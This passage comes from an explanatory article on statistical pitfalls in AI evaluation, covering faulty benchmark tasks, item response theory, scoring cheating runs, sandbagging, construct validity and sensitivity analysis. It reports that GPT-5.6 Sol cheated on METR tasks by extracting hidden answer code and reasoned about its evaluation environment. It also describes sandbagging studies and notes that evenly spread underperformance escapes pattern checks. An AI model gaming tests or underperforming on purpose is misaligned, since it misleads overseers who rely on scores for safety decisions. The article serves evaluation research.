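Kwa's January note for METR applies this to time horizons. If faulty tasks make benchmark scores level off at 98%, no system reaches 99% at any task length, and every system's estimated 99% horizon is zero. Kwa concludes that the share of wrong labels must be far below 1%, and that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. A system that fails 1% of the time passes 300 unrelated tasks in a row only 4.9% of the time, so a perfect record on that many is reasonable evidence of at least 99% reliability. The tasks need to be diverse because a set of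 similar tasks could leave out the kind that the system fails.

### Finding broken tasks with a floor and a ceiling

An item response model can help auditors decide which tasks to check. The two-parameter model assumes that a very strong system always succeeds and a very weak one always fails. The four-parameter model relaxes both assumptions:

P(success) = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

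A task's floor is the success rate of a very weak system, such as 25% from guessing among four options, and its ceiling is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. A task with a wrong answer key tends to have a low ceiling, because the strongest systems give the right answer and are marked wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the item response model to 114 AI models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the AI models' abilities, then fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. If a ceiling of 0 fitted better, stronger AI models were less likely to match the answer key, so the question was suspect. Strong AI models, not human experts, judged 95% of the 200 most suspect questions to be mislabelled.

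The full model's estimates sometimes settled on a poor solution, and restricting the ceiling to two fixed values avoided this. But a low ceiling does not prove that the key is wrong, because the question may instead be ambiguous or too hard for even the best models tested. Contamination can also keep this method from detecting a wrong key, because a model that has learned the key will give the same wrong answer. One model trained to score answers matched the wrong keys on 78% of the questions that Land and Bikel flagged, compared with 38% for similar models.

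Adding floor and ceiling parameters doesn't always improve the statistical model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted data from eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 AI models. By AIC, a standard criterion, adding a floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, and adding both a floor and a ceiling improved it on none. BIC, which is stricter, never favoured either addition.

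Even the two-parameter model was unstable without priors. When the team split the AI models into two halves, the 25 questions that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Suitable priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed these statistical models. Human tests may have thousands of test-takers, while METR's suite has results from a few dozen systems, too few to estimate a ceiling for each task.

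### How to score cheating

Sound tasks can still produce false passes if a system finds a way to pass without solving them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

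| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks that the system completes by permitted means |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Tasks that it would complete if its cheating runs had gone like its other runs |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given | Tasks that it gets past the scoring program by any means |

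Each interval accounts for random error under one rule but not for the choice of rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a system makes 100 runs, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. If cheating had been impossible, the success rate would have been between 30%, if all 40 cheating runs had failed, and 70%, if they had all succeeded. The strict and lenient rules therefore give lower and upper bounds on the honest success rate.

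The middle figure, 50%, is correct only if the system would have succeeded without cheating as often in the runs where it cheated as in the other runs. A system may well cheat most when it can't find an honest solution, in which case 50% is too high. Dropping runs can also remove the most useful evidence. In METR's data, dropping them left several informative long tasks with no results, which helps explain an interval that extends to 11,400 hours.

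The bounds rely on the evaluator detecting every case of cheating. If 5 of the 30 apparently honest successes involved undetected cheating, the lower bound falls to 25%. The bounds are also less strict for time horizons than for success rates, because the logistic curve can give a shorter 50% horizon when results improve, as it did when METR improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on short tasks.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a system cheats. Evaluators can therefore learn more by closing the loophole and repeating the affected tasks than by debating how to score the old runs. If they can't repeat the tasks, they have to rely on other evidence. METR used benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

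### Performance below capability

A system can also score below what it is able to do. Evaluators may give it poor prompts, unsuitable tools or too small a computing budget, which is called under-elicitation. A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If the capability of interest is what the system can do under the best available conditions, a simple model for both is

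observed score = capability − shortfall + random error, where the shortfall is zero or more.

The shortfall between a system's score and its capability can't be negative, so averaging many runs or benchmarks doesn't cancel it out. A score is therefore evidence for a lower limit on capability, but safety decisions often require an upper limit.

The size of the shortfall can't be estimated from scores alone. An average score of 60 is equally likely if capability is 60 and the shortfall is 0, or if capability is 80 and the shortfall is 20. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the difference between capability and shortfall. In a Bayesian model with a flat prior on capability, the posterior for the shortfall is the same as its prior. Suppose the standard error is 2 and the shortfall has an exponential prior with mean 5. The posterior mean of capability is then 65, and there is a 5%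 chance that capability exceeds about 75. If the prior mean is 10 instead, these figures rise to 70 and about 90. Even unlimited runs would not change either posterior mean if the average score stayed at 60.

Economists use the same equation to estimate how far companies fall short of the best possible output. They assume that random error is symmetrical, so an unusually long tail of poor results suggests a shortfall. The method needs data on many comparable companies and assumptions about how both the random error and the shortfall are distributed. With AI systems, a long tail of low scores may only mean that some systems are weak.

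A shortfall in measured capability affects trends if it changes over time. If true capability rises by 15 points a year and the shortfall grows by 3 points a year, measured capability rises by only 12. This could happen if newer systems recognised evaluations more often and behaved differently in them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, although such reasoning doesn't show that a system held back.

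Evaluators can learn about the shortfall by changing the conditions and seeing whether the score rises. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested this in an exercise where one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones. Better prompts did not reliably restore full performance, but further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training also sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

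In the equation, a rise of 10 points shows that the shortfall was at least 10 points, apart from random error, but doesn't show what caused it. The cause may not matter for estimating capability. But the training may also have taught the system something new, in which case the higher score describes a different system.

The pattern of passes and failures can also help identify errors that are not random. In a Rasch model, a system with an ability of 1 has a 70% chance of passing an easy task with a difficulty of −2 and failing a hard one with a difficulty of 2. It has a 1.3% chance of failing the easy task and passing the hard one. If a system often fails easy tasks while passing hard ones, something other than ability is probably affecting its results.

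Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic based on this idea on models instructed to be especially cautious during a safety evaluation. The benchmark measured refusals of harmful requests, but the same statistics apply to capability. They detected at least 80% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At these rates, if one system in 20 behaved this way, only about 30% of the flagged systems would be real cases.

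If a system lowers its performance evenly across all questions, its pattern of answers looks normal, and the statistical model estimates a lower ability. Detecting the change requires an estimate of the system's ability from when it was performing normally. A new system that has always underperformed evenly would pass both the pattern check and the comparison with earlier estimates.

### Scores that partly measure something else

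A score without any of these faults can still be misleading if success also depends on abilities other than the one being measured. Suppose two systems each solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems, but the grader accepts only answers in a strict format. If one system gets the format right 99% of the time and the other 85%, they score about 69% and 60%. More runs would not remove this gap, even though the systems are equally good at mathematics.

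A test has construct validity if its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, at least some tasks required a structured output format, as in the mathematics example. Bean and colleagues recommend testing side skills such as formatting separately and letting a system retry after a formatting error.

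These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they both read. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies have released themselves.

Correlations between benchmarks provide a statistical check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same capability should produce scores that agree with one another and differ from those of tests of other capabilities. Multidimensional item response models apply this to single questions by giving each system several abilities:

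log-odds of success = (weight 1 × ability 1) + (weight 2 × ability 2) − difficulty.

The weights show which abilities a question depends on. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, fitted a model of this type to results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The researchers did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure. They identified the two main dimensions that the fit produced as safety and general reasoning.

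Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but BBQ, a social bias test that evaluators usually group with safety tests, depended much more on general reasoning. A low score may therefore partly reflect trouble following the question. WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, also depended more on reasoning than on safety. In Ai2's version, systems score well whether they refuse to give the dangerous information or don't know it, so systems with stronger reasoning tended to score lower.

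The dimensions depend on the benchmarks in the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed only safety benchmarks and found three dimensions: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Together they explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single dimension. Neither analysis can separate two abilities that always rise together in the models tested. If every model with better reasoning also formatted its answers better, we could not tell from the data which of the two a question required.

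### Sensitivity analysis

When the data can't determine the size of an error, an analyst can try different sizes and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the system that solved 62 of 100 tasks would need extra safeguards if its true success rate on valid tasks were above 75%. The table combines possible numbers of unsolvable tasks with a possible shortfall, and leaves out random error.

| Unsolvable tasks | No shortfall | Shortfall of 5 points | Shortfall of 10 points |
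|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% |

Within these ranges, neither error alone can raise the estimate to the 75% threshold. Without a shortfall, 18 of the 38 failed tasks would have to be unsolvable for the estimate to reach it. Together, the two errors can raise the estimate above 75%, and an evaluator could look for evidence about the combinations that do.

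Bounds become wide when several errors can occur at once, here from 62% to 78.9%. An analyst can instead get a single probability by adding a term for each bias and giving it an explicit prior. If the number of unsolvable tasks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the shortfall anything from 0 to 10 points, the chance that the true rate is above 75% is 11%. If the shortfall's range is instead 0 to 20 points, the chance is 52%. As with the tight prior on the judge's bias, a precise answer can come almost entirely from an assumption. Both results use the same runs, and more runs would not show which prior is right.
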